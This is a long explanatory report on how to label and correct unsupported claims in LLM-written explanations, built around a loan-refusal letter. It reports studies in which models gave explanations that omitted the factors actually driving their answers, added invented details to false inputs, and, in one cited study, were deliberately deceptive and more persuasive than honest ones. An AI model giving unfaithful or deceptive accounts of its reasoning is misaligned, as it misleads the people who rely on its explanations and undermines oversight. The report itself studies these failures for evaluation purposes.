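In the procedure here, both versions are speculation because both concern a plan that the file doesn't reveal. The checker should add a note that the explanation states the guess as fact, since the blunt version is more likely to mislead. The label changes only when the content does:

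| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "You may be planning to borrow elsewhere" | Speculation |
| "You are planning to borrow elsewhere" | Speculation, stated as fact |
| "You applied to another bank last week" | Fabricated fact, if no record of an application exists |

The last sentence describes an event, so someone can check whether it happened. Models often add such an event to support a guess, and a checker who has already labelled the guess as speculation can miss the event.

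#### A supplied input that is wrong

If a clerk copied another customer's late payment into the applicant's record, an explanation that mentioned the payment would be supported but false, because the record itself would be wrong. The checker should keep the label "supported", add "input error" and send the record for correction. If the explanation also mentioned that the applicant had ignored three reminders, and the file contained no reminders, that part would be a fabricated fact.

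Models often add such details to false input. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this with medical questions that each contained one invented detail. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, the test used 300 questions, and the invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". Six models accepted or elaborated on the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases. One model described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced the problem.

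Repeating the name "Helkand Disease" is an input error because the name came from the question, while the genetic cause and the diarrhoea are fabricated facts because the model added them. Allaf and Ozcan built this distinction into their test. Forty-five of its 100 questions named something that doesn't exist, so any substantial detail in the answer had to be unsupported.

An input can also contradict itself. If the payment record showed no late payments but a note in the file read "paid late in June", any definite claim about whether the June payment was late would agree with one and contradict the other. The checker should find out which is right before labelling the claim. If nobody can, the explanation should report the conflict.

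### Claims about a system's own reasons

A sentence such as "I weighed your income most" is easy to label in the loan case. The attribution table shows that loan length counted most, so the claim contradicts the input. The "I" is also wrong, because a separate scoring system made the decision.

Labelling is harder when the language model made the decision itself and there is no table. The applicant's record might show an income of €31,000, but it can't show how much weight the model gave that income, so checking every fact in the record would not make the claim any more certain.

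#### A false fact and a false account

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) illustrates the difference with two invented film recommendations. In one, a system that compares the content of films recommends *The Bourne Identity* to someone who liked *Casino Royale*, "because it is also in Paris". This claim about the films is false, as a reader could confirm in a film guide.

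In the other, the explanation is that *The Bourne Identity* is an action film about a spy, like the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films the user enjoys. All of that is true, but it is a false account of how the system works, because the system recommends whatever people with similar tastes liked and doesn't compare the content of films. A checker couldn't find this error with a film guide and would need to know how the system makes its recommendations.

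An attribution table helps with this, but it is also only evidence about the system. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME, two common methods of producing such tables. The methods agreed on eight of the top ten features but only one of the top three, so which features "counted most" may depend on the method. They also found that a record of past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features. Past defaults still mattered because they had helped determine the applicant's credit grade, which ranked second. An explanation that left them out could match the table and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

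#### Evidence that models misreport their reasons

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation is just more predicted text. The explanation can't report how the model produced its answer unless the model has access to a record of that process. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A model's confirmation of its own claim is therefore not an outside source.

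In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates, a man or a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, even though she now had the other candidate's qualities. Its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender.

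Their method generalises this. They change or remove one detail of a question at a time, measure how much the model's answers shift, and compare that with how often its explanations imply that the detail mattered. In one medical question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included:

| Detail in the question | Effect on the model's answers (0 = none) | Explanations that cite it |
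|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |

The detail with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. Across 30 medical questions, the correlation between the details' effects and their mentions in the explanations was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sample was small, the estimates are very uncertain, and all three models are now old.

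AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, studied four small models that predicted loan repayment, bankruptcy and the expiry of professional licences. They asked each model whether a feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared the answer with SHAP values for the model's own predictions. When the models also had to give a reason, their answers matched the SHAP values 29% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the prompt asked about a feature's effect on the task in general, so the answers may have been claims about bankruptcy itself, for example, rather than about how the model predicted it.

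#### Evidence that the explanations still help

The most encouraging results come from the test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which an observer predicts a model's answers to altered questions. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models acted as the observers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

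gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predicted 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were useful on average.

Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as a model's own. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. The difference was small but consistent across all five model families. This is evidence against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument, since it suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply.

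Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

These findings are compatible with Matton and colleagues' results because an explanation can leave out an important factor and still help an observer predict most answers. A gain averaged over thousands of questions doesn't show whether one applicant received an accurate explanation. The average gain also varied widely by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

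#### Labelling the claim

Without further evidence, "I weighed your income most" is speculation about a mechanism, even though the system that wrote it also made the decision. Testing the system could change the label. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the standard that an explanation should mention an added factor if and only if the factor changed the decision.

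A lender could apply a similar standard by rerunning the application with only the income changed, then doing the same for each of the other features. It would need several runs of each version because the model's answers can vary. It should also compare risk scores where it can, since a change in income might shift the score substantially without reversing the refusal. The request for an explanation should stay the same throughout because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, asking a model to explain itself may affect its decision.

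The tests would support the claim if changes in income moved the score more than comparable changes in any other feature. If changes in income barely moved the score, the claim would be a mistaken fact about the system, even if the income figure was accurate.

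## How far human and automated labels can be relied on

The labels on the loan explanation are one checker's judgement. A second checker might call "you are a poor risk" a generalisation instead of speculation, or accept it as supported by the refusal. Anyone who counts such labels or uses them to compare models needs to know how often two people would choose the same labels, and how often a program's labels would match a person's.

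### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of claims to which two labellers give the same label. It can be misleadingly high, because most claims in a decent explanation are supported, and two people who label nearly everything "supported" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 claims from loan explanations:

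| | Second labeller: supported | Second labeller: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: supported | 80 | 5 |
| First labeller: unsupported | 5 | 10 |

Two labelers agree on 90 of 100 claims, so raw agreement is 90%. Each labels 85% of the claims "supported". By chance, both would say "supported" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and "unsupported" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), for a total of 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Under a common rule of thumb, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

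*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports a case in which raw agreement was 75% but kappa was negative. Two reviewers read the same 20 claims and decided, among other things, whether the evidence for each one was truly mixed. One reviewer picked three claims as mixed and the other picked two, with none in common. They agreed only that the other 15 were not mixed, which was the easy part of the task. The agreement expected by chance was 78%, slightly above the actual 75%, so kappa was −0.14.

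The same kappa can also correspond to very different rates of raw agreement. In the study of defensive writing by Liao and colleagues, two doctoral students judged how well the reported results supported 40 claims from computer science papers. They agreed on 30 claims (75%), with a kappa of 0.66. Two language models that checked rewritten paragraphs for unsupported caveats agreed on 97.2% of sentences, also with a kappa of 0.66. Chance agreement was only about 26% for the students, who had five labels to choose from, but about 92% for the models, because few sentences contained an unsupported caveat.

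### Where people disagree

People agree most when they are given the evidence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers about rumours on Japanese social media. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, using the passages the first annotators had relied on. Both matched the original label on 94% of those claims. This shows that the passages justified the labels, but not that the new annotators would have found the same passages themselves.

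| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Niwa and colleagues | Claims, with the deciding passage supplied | 94% |
| Guo and colleagues (*CANDY*) | Flaws in fact-checking explanations | 0.76, where 1 is perfect |
| Zhu and colleagues (sensor audit) | Whether an explanation overreached at all | 75% |
| Liao and colleagues | How well results supported claims from research papers | 75%, kappa 0.66 |
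| Xu | Claims, with five possible labels | 50%, kappa 0.35 |

The sensor audit's 75% agreement is weaker evidence than the other 75% figure because the audit asked a yes-or-no question, which makes chance agreement more likely. Agreement of 75% would mean a kappa of 0.5 if each labeller had found overreach in half of the explanations, but only about 0.22 if each had found it in 80% of them.

People agreed least on whether evidence is mixed or settles the question, which may be partly because some claims are vague. One person reread Xu's 20 claims without the evidence and judged that nine couldn't be clearly true or false as written. Four didn't say when they were supposed to hold, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them. The claim with the least certain label in the loan explanation, "You are a poor risk", has the second problem.

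It is also hard to agree on whether a text withdraws a claim or only weakens it. In Liao and colleagues' check against full papers, a language model marked 46 claims as retracted. Two students then read 58 rewritten claims, including those 46. Both saw a retraction in 18 of the 58, and at least one did in 28.

None of these figures measures how well people can tell a generalisation from speculation. *CANDY* puts both in one category, and the sensor audit's figure covers overreach of any kind. This distinction is probably one of the harder ones to label reliably, because it often depends on a pattern that the explanation relies on but doesn't state.

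### Entailment models

An *entailment model* is a small language model trained to classify a passage as supporting a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. These models need little compute, so many automatic checkers use them.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared a natural language inference (NLI) model with three small general-purpose models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each checker received the five most relevant sentences from the source. For each label, the table gives *precision*, which is how often the checker was right when it used the label, and *recall*, which is the share of claims deserving the label that got it.

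| Checker | Support (precision / recall) | Contradict (precision / recall) | Not enough evidence (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 56% / 68% | 15% / 89% | 69% / 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94% / 63% | 77% / 80% | 76% / 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% / 74% | 75% / 39% | 78% / 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% / 82% | 37% / 27% | 84% / 80% |

The entailment model almost never used the label "not enough evidence". Of the 1,025 claims that should have received it, the model labeled 531 contradicted and 447 supported. A checker like this would probably label the central bank study in sentence C contradicted or supported, even though the file doesn't mention it.

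Much of the error came from how the researchers combined the scores. The entailment model rated each sentence separately, and the final verdict compared only the scores for support and contradiction, ignoring the score for "neither". For one claim, 97% of the weighted score was for "neither", but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards support, so the verdict was "support". On the part of the test where every claim was either supported or contradicted, the model got 74% right, about as many as the larger models. A different scoring rule might therefore help a lot.

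The larger models made different mistakes. Qwen3 labelled a third of the supported claims "not enough evidence", and Llama gave the same label to 40% of the contradicted claims. Mistral labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims "support", the most dangerous mistake for someone checking a loan explanation. All the contradicted claims came from one dataset and all the claims without enough evidence came from another, so some of these differences may reflect the subject matter rather than the label.

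Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried accepting "support" or "contradict" only when the entailment model and a larger model agreed, and answering "not enough evidence" otherwise. With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. When the two models agreed, their verdict was right 91% of the time. But they agreed on only 31% of claims, so sending every disagreement to a person would mean checking the other 69% by hand.

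### Judge models

Stronger models also tend to avoid the labels that leave a question open. Xu gave four judge models claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, along with the evidence that human annotators had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The table shows how often they chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was one of the other two:

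| Judge | Conflicting evidence | Insufficient evidence | Conflicting evidence, with minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

One example was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. An earlier panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, so asking judges how confident they are would not have caught this error.

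The first two columns come from a prompt that defined "conflicting" in detail, told the judges not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and gave three worked examples. The last column comes from a prompt that gave each label only a brief gloss. The detailed prompt cut the errors by a quarter to two thirds without making the judges overuse "conflicting" on one-sided evidence. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, removing the examples made little difference, so nearly all of the improvement came from the definition and the instruction. A prompt for a judge model should therefore define the open labels at least as carefully as the others.

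The judges could often detect the conflict when asked about it directly. In a separate conversation, Xu asked whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Making the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four, but it also led to new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting.

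Voting can hide a judge's dissent. In 13 of the 27 cases where the earlier panel wrongly picked a side, one of its three judges had chosen an open label but was outvoted. A split vote is a good reason to have a person review the claim.

These error rates depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, and Xu's two reviewers could not agree on which claims deserved that label, so some of the judges' supposed errors may be reasonable readings. This applies less to the insufficient claims, but there were only 35 of those.

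#### A label that failed completely

Liao and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the claims that GPT-6-astra retracted had been overstated. The judge compared 482 claims with a summary of each paper's evidence. Two students then labelled 40 of those claims from the same material, without seeing the judge's answers.

| Judge's label | Claims checked | Both students agreed with the judge |
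|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 9 |
| Explains a result, neither confirmed nor refuted | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered by the evidence | 8 | 4 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 12 | 0 |

The students confirmed most of the "supported" labels and none of the "overstated or contradicted" ones, a difference that an average over all 40 claims would not show.

Relying on the judge's labels could have changed the study's conclusion. The judge labeled 30% of the claims that GPT-6-astra retracted after a request to address reviewers' concerns as supported, and only 7% as overstated or contradicted. This would suggest that the model mostly withdrew sound claims. Two other students read the full papers. Among the 18 changes that both called retractions, they agreed that eight concerned overstated or contradicted claims and eight concerned explanations of results. There was no claim among the 18 that both students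 considered supported. Liao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's labels.

#### What the judge splits up

A judge's errors also depend on which text it splits into claims. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested judges on answers that contained only half of a reference answer. Every statement in them was correct, but the right label was "partially supported" because the answers were incomplete.

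| Judge | Partial answers found by splitting the answer | Partial answers found by splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 74.5% |

A judge that splits an answer into statements can confirm each one and still miss an omission, because it has no list of what the answer should contain. When the fault was a common misconception that contradicted the reference, splitting the answer worked at least as well as assessing it as a whole. For explanations, this means splitting the explanation to find unsupported claims and splitting the evidence to find omissions, such as the main reason missing from a refusal letter. Zhang made the partial answers by cutting complete ones in half, so omissions in real explanations may be harder to find.

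### Judges that search for evidence

A judge with search has to find the right source and read it. Niwa and colleagues measured the two steps separately by giving six models different amounts of material. Their score is the average F1 over the three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), with a maximum of 1.

| Material supplied with the claim | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
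| None | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The passage that decides the label | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A long extract from the page containing it | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The models did about equally well when given the deciding passage, but the gap between the best and worst tripled when they had to choose among pages. The performance of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely fell at that last step, while that of the four smaller open models fell more. A test that always supplies the right passage therefore poorly predicts how a judge will perform with search. Even the test in the last row was easier than real search, because the right passage was always among the extracts.

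The four open models also did much worse when they saw the question and the full answer that the claim came from. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, although the prompt warned that the answer might be wrong. A fluent explanation can apparently make its claims look true to a weak judge. It is safer to write any necessary context into the claim and leave out the rest of the explanation.

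All six models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but scored only 67.0% on direct answers. In an explanation of a loan refusal, the direct answers are the reasons for the refusal, which matter most to the applicant.

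Search-based scores can also be raised by true claims that have nothing to do with the question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five methods of training models to make fewer factual errors. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers. Adding accurate remarks about banking could likewise raise a loan explanation's score. The study also found that changing the judge or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

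### Why rare errors cause many false alarms

The share of claims that a checker flags can be far from the share that are unsupported. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. They used two automatic verifiers to check whether the comments supported the claims attributed to them. Both verifiers flagged some claims as unsupported, but they disagreed so much that Goyal and colleagues treat neither verifier's rate as a precise estimate.

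Such rates are hard to estimate partly because false alarms add up quickly when most claims are fine. Suppose 20 of 200 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Supported | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Only 16 of the checker's 34 flags (47%) are correct, although it labels 178 of the 200 claims (89%) correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between checkers, because one that labeled every claim as supported would score 90% without identifying any unsupported claims.

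False alarms are a bigger problem when a checker looks for only one kind of error. In the browser summaries of news articles, about 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article. At that rate, 200 claims would include five contradictions. A contradiction checker with the same error rates would find four of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

If someone has measured the checker's error rates by hand, they can correct the total:

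true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, 17% of claims are flagged, so the true share of unsupported claims is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. This result is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the checker had wrongly flagged 12% of supported claims instead of 10%, the same 17% would mean that only about 7% were unsupported. The error rates also need to be measured on similar explanations, because a checker tested on encyclopedia articles may behave differently on loan refusals.

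### A labelling protocol

A lender that wanted to check its explanations regularly could work like this:

1. *Two people label the same claims separately.* They use the saved input and the same ordered questions, and they don't see each other's labels or a program's. The lender calculates raw agreement and kappa before they discuss anything, and counts how often they agree on each label.
2. *Written rules settle disagreements.* The lender writes the rules before the labelling starts, and a third person decides the cases that the rules don't cover.
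3. *A judge model labels the remaining claims, and a person checks a sample of each label.* The sample includes claims that the judge called supported, because that is where missed errors end up.
4. *The lender reports a rate for each kind*, with the number of claims checked and the agreement between labellers.

Niwa and colleagues' rules are a useful starting point for the second step. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another found too little to decide, they used the label backed by evidence. If annotators found evidence on opposite sides, they used the majority label. These rules and a few others settled 98% of the labels on whether claims were true. The first rule is reasonable because one person may find a passage that others miss, but it also lets one person who misreads a passage override two who were right. A second person should therefore read the passage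 before the label becomes final. The rules for labeling the four kinds should also cover common borderline cases, such as whether "your low savings" is a fabricated fact or a guess.

For the third step, even 12 claims per label can be enough to show that a label doesn't work, as they were in Liao and colleagues' check. Estimating an error rate takes more claims, and with 100 randomly chosen per label, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way.

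In the example with 200 claims, a person could check all 34 flagged claims and 50 of the 166 that passed. If one of those 50 were unsupported, the estimate for all 166 would be about three. Adding the 16 confirmed flags gives a total of 19, close to the true figure of 20. If the lender simply pooled the 84 checked claims, 17 of which are unsupported, the estimated rate would be 20%, about twice the true rate of 10%.

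Human labelling is slow but affordable for a sample. In Niwa and colleagues' study, each annotator took about three minutes per claim, and three labels for one claim cost about $7.50. At that speed, two people who each labelled the same 200 claims would need about 20 hours in total. Searching for a study that may not exist could take longer, because those annotators chose from pages someone else had already collected.

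The final report might state that 5 of the 200 claims contradicted the input, 6 were fabricated facts, 6 were unsupported generalisations and 3 were speculation. It should give separate figures for the claims that explain the decision, so that accurate background details don't hide errors in the reasons. It should also name the judge model, the service that ran it and the prompt. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, the verdicts differed 22% of the time.

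## How each kind affects trust and decisions, and how to respond

A lender that finds 20 unsupported claims among 200 still has to decide which to correct, which to delete and which to deal with first. Those decisions depend partly on how the claims affect readers.

### What explanations do to readers

People are more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it comes with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water, after seeing the answer given by a fictional AI model, "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

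| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, people put their chance of asking one at 65.3%, compared with 27.6% when it came with only an explanation.

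The sources probably helped because most of them were accurate and relevant. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but ignored them. (People who open links may also be more careful in general.)

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference. People could see both halves of each contradiction on the screen,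 whereas sentence B of the loan explanation contradicts an attribution table that the applicant may never see.

#### Reasoning traces, summaries and one-sided explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared types of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The problems were too hard for most participants to check, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

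One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
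|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column *false trust*. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but their figures show that it was highest with no explanation. They suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it. Their concern has some support in the column for wrong answers, where one-sided explanations raised acceptance by about four percentage points. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference that small. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations is suggestive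 at best.

The two-sided explanations are still promising because they were the only type that clearly moved both figures in the right direction. But participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, the nearest match to a loan applicant, were slightly more accurate with the full trace. In this group, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the full trace, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, and 46.7% with the answer alone.

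Testing explanations by asking whether readers like them can be misleading. Participants rated the one-sided explanations helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of those judgements were correct.

#### Deliberate deception and correction

The faults in these experiments were accidental, whereas *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations meant to mislead. The paper distinguishes a false headline, a false verdict on a headline, and an explanation that makes the false verdict seem logical. Deceptive systems that explained themselves were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. These findings show how persuasive a false explanation can be, but they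 don't measure the persuasiveness of the average loan letter, because a lender's model isn't instructed to deceive.

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. A later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting the theory. The reversal is a reason to send a correction when a faulty explanation has already gone out, although the experiments tested belief in conspiracy theories, not beliefs about matters such as why a bank refused a loan.

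#### Trust after people notice an error

Experiments rarely follow participants afterwards. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such models, 49% reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% that they had lowered it slightly and 31% that they had lowered it a lot. Many adjusted their trust to the task. One participant would accept an answer fully "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% if it had to be correct.

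In the same survey, 38% said they always checked what the model told them, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. People probably check less than these figures suggest. Some of those who said they checked everything also said they relied on the model's summaries without question, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Several people checked only when an answer looked wrong, which gives little protection against a false claim that sounds reasonable. Some lost trust only during the survey, after seeing its example of a hallucination.

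### Comparing the four kinds

None of these studies directly compares the four kinds of unsupported claim, so what follows is reasoning about how each kind works, with evidence from the studies where it applies.

| Kind | Who can detect it | Effect on the decision or an appeal | Likely effect on later trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the input | Anyone who holds the record | Sends the appeal after the wrong reason | Large and quick, because the error is plain |
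| Fabricated fact | Anyone willing to search, or the person concerned if it is a private detail | Lends the decision authority it doesn't have | Large if someone finds out, and likely to spread to genuine sources |
| Unsupported generalisation | Someone who knows the case and has figures for the group | Replaces facts about the person with a belief about a type | Gradual, and worst among people who don't fit the type |
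| Speculation | Sometimes only the person concerned, and sometimes nobody | Adds a reason that nobody can test | Hard to predict, because the guess may never be exposed |

A *contradiction* is the easiest kind to prove and can still do the most practical damage. An applicant who believes sentence B may spend weeks collecting bank statements to show that they paid on time. The lender can then truthfully reply that payment history counted in the applicant's favour, and nobody will have discussed the 48-month term. The applicant knows whether they paid late but needs the attribution table to see how payment history affected the score, so sending the table with the letter would let them catch the error. The self-contradictions in Theta's answers suggest that people become more cautious when they can see both statements.

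A *fabricated fact* makes a decision look better founded than it is. Several people in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible. Ryser and colleagues report from earlier research that people tend to trust answers with references, even invented ones, but usually trust them less after checking. In sentence C, the central bank study might persuade an applicant that an appeal is hopeless. A model can write that sentence in a moment, but disproving it requires searching several central banks' publications. If the invented detail is about the applicant's own life, the applicant may spot it at once but have no document to disprove it.

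With a *generalisation*, there may be no single fact for the applicant to correct. Proof that they manage money well wouldn't disprove "people who choose long terms manage money badly", because a general tendency allows exceptions. Sentence D may also mislead a loan officer into giving less weight to the clean payment record, even though only that record is about the applicant. When the type of person a model generalises about matches a social group, as with the employees who had short work histories, that group suffers more of the harm.

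*Speculation* about motives or feelings can change how people see themselves. Suppose an app tells a student that their inactive Saturday "may reflect social withdrawal". A student who remembers having a cold may dismiss this. But people don't always know why they felt or acted as they did, and a student who is unsure may accept the suggestion and start to read other quiet days the same way. The study of sensor explanations measured what the models wrote, not how students reacted, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Sentence E carries less of this risk because the applicant knows their own plans, but they can't easily prove that they don't intend to borrow elsewhere.

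All four kinds become harder to detect once someone saves the explanation to the file. If the lender stores sentence E as a note, the next model may receive "may be planning to borrow elsewhere" in its input, and a checker could then label the same guess as supported. Lenders should store generated explanations separately from the evidence and mark them as generated.

Which errors to address first depends on their place in the argument as well as their kind. An invented study in a closing remark may do less harm than a guess given as the main reason for a refusal. Among claims that give reasons for the decision, contradictions are a sensible place to start, since they are easy to confirm and the record usually contains the correct information.

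### Responding to each kind

An evidence-bounded prompt can reduce the number of unsupported claims, but the ones that remain need different treatment.

A contradiction should be *corrected to match the record*. Deleting sentence B would remove the error but leave the applicant unaware that their payment history had helped. Any sentence that relied on the false claim, such as advice to "pay on time for the next year", must also be removed.

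A checker who finds a fabricated fact should remove it and recheck the passages around it. Deleting only "A 2024 central bank study found that" from sentence C leaves "such loans default twice as often", an invented figure that now has no source to look up. The model may also have fabricated several details together, as it did with the police report and the government confirmation in the Chinese rumour about a butcher, so a checker who finds one invented source should look up every other source in the same explanation. A mistaken fact only needs the right figure or date, if it is still relevant.

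A writer can sometimes fix an unsupported generalisation by narrowing its scope or adding the missing fact about the case. Figures from the lender's own customers could support a narrower claim about those customers, but a claim about the applicant would also need a fact from the file that links the applicant to the pattern.

Speculation should either be labelled as a hypothesis and given with competing explanations, or be cut. It is worth keeping only if some evidence favours it and the reader can test it. Sentence E does not meet both conditions, so it should be cut.

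Applied to the loan explanation, these responses give:

| Sentence | What the checker does | Text that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps it | "The 48-month term counted most against you." |
| B | Deletes the late payments and corrects the direction | "Your payment history counted in your favour." |
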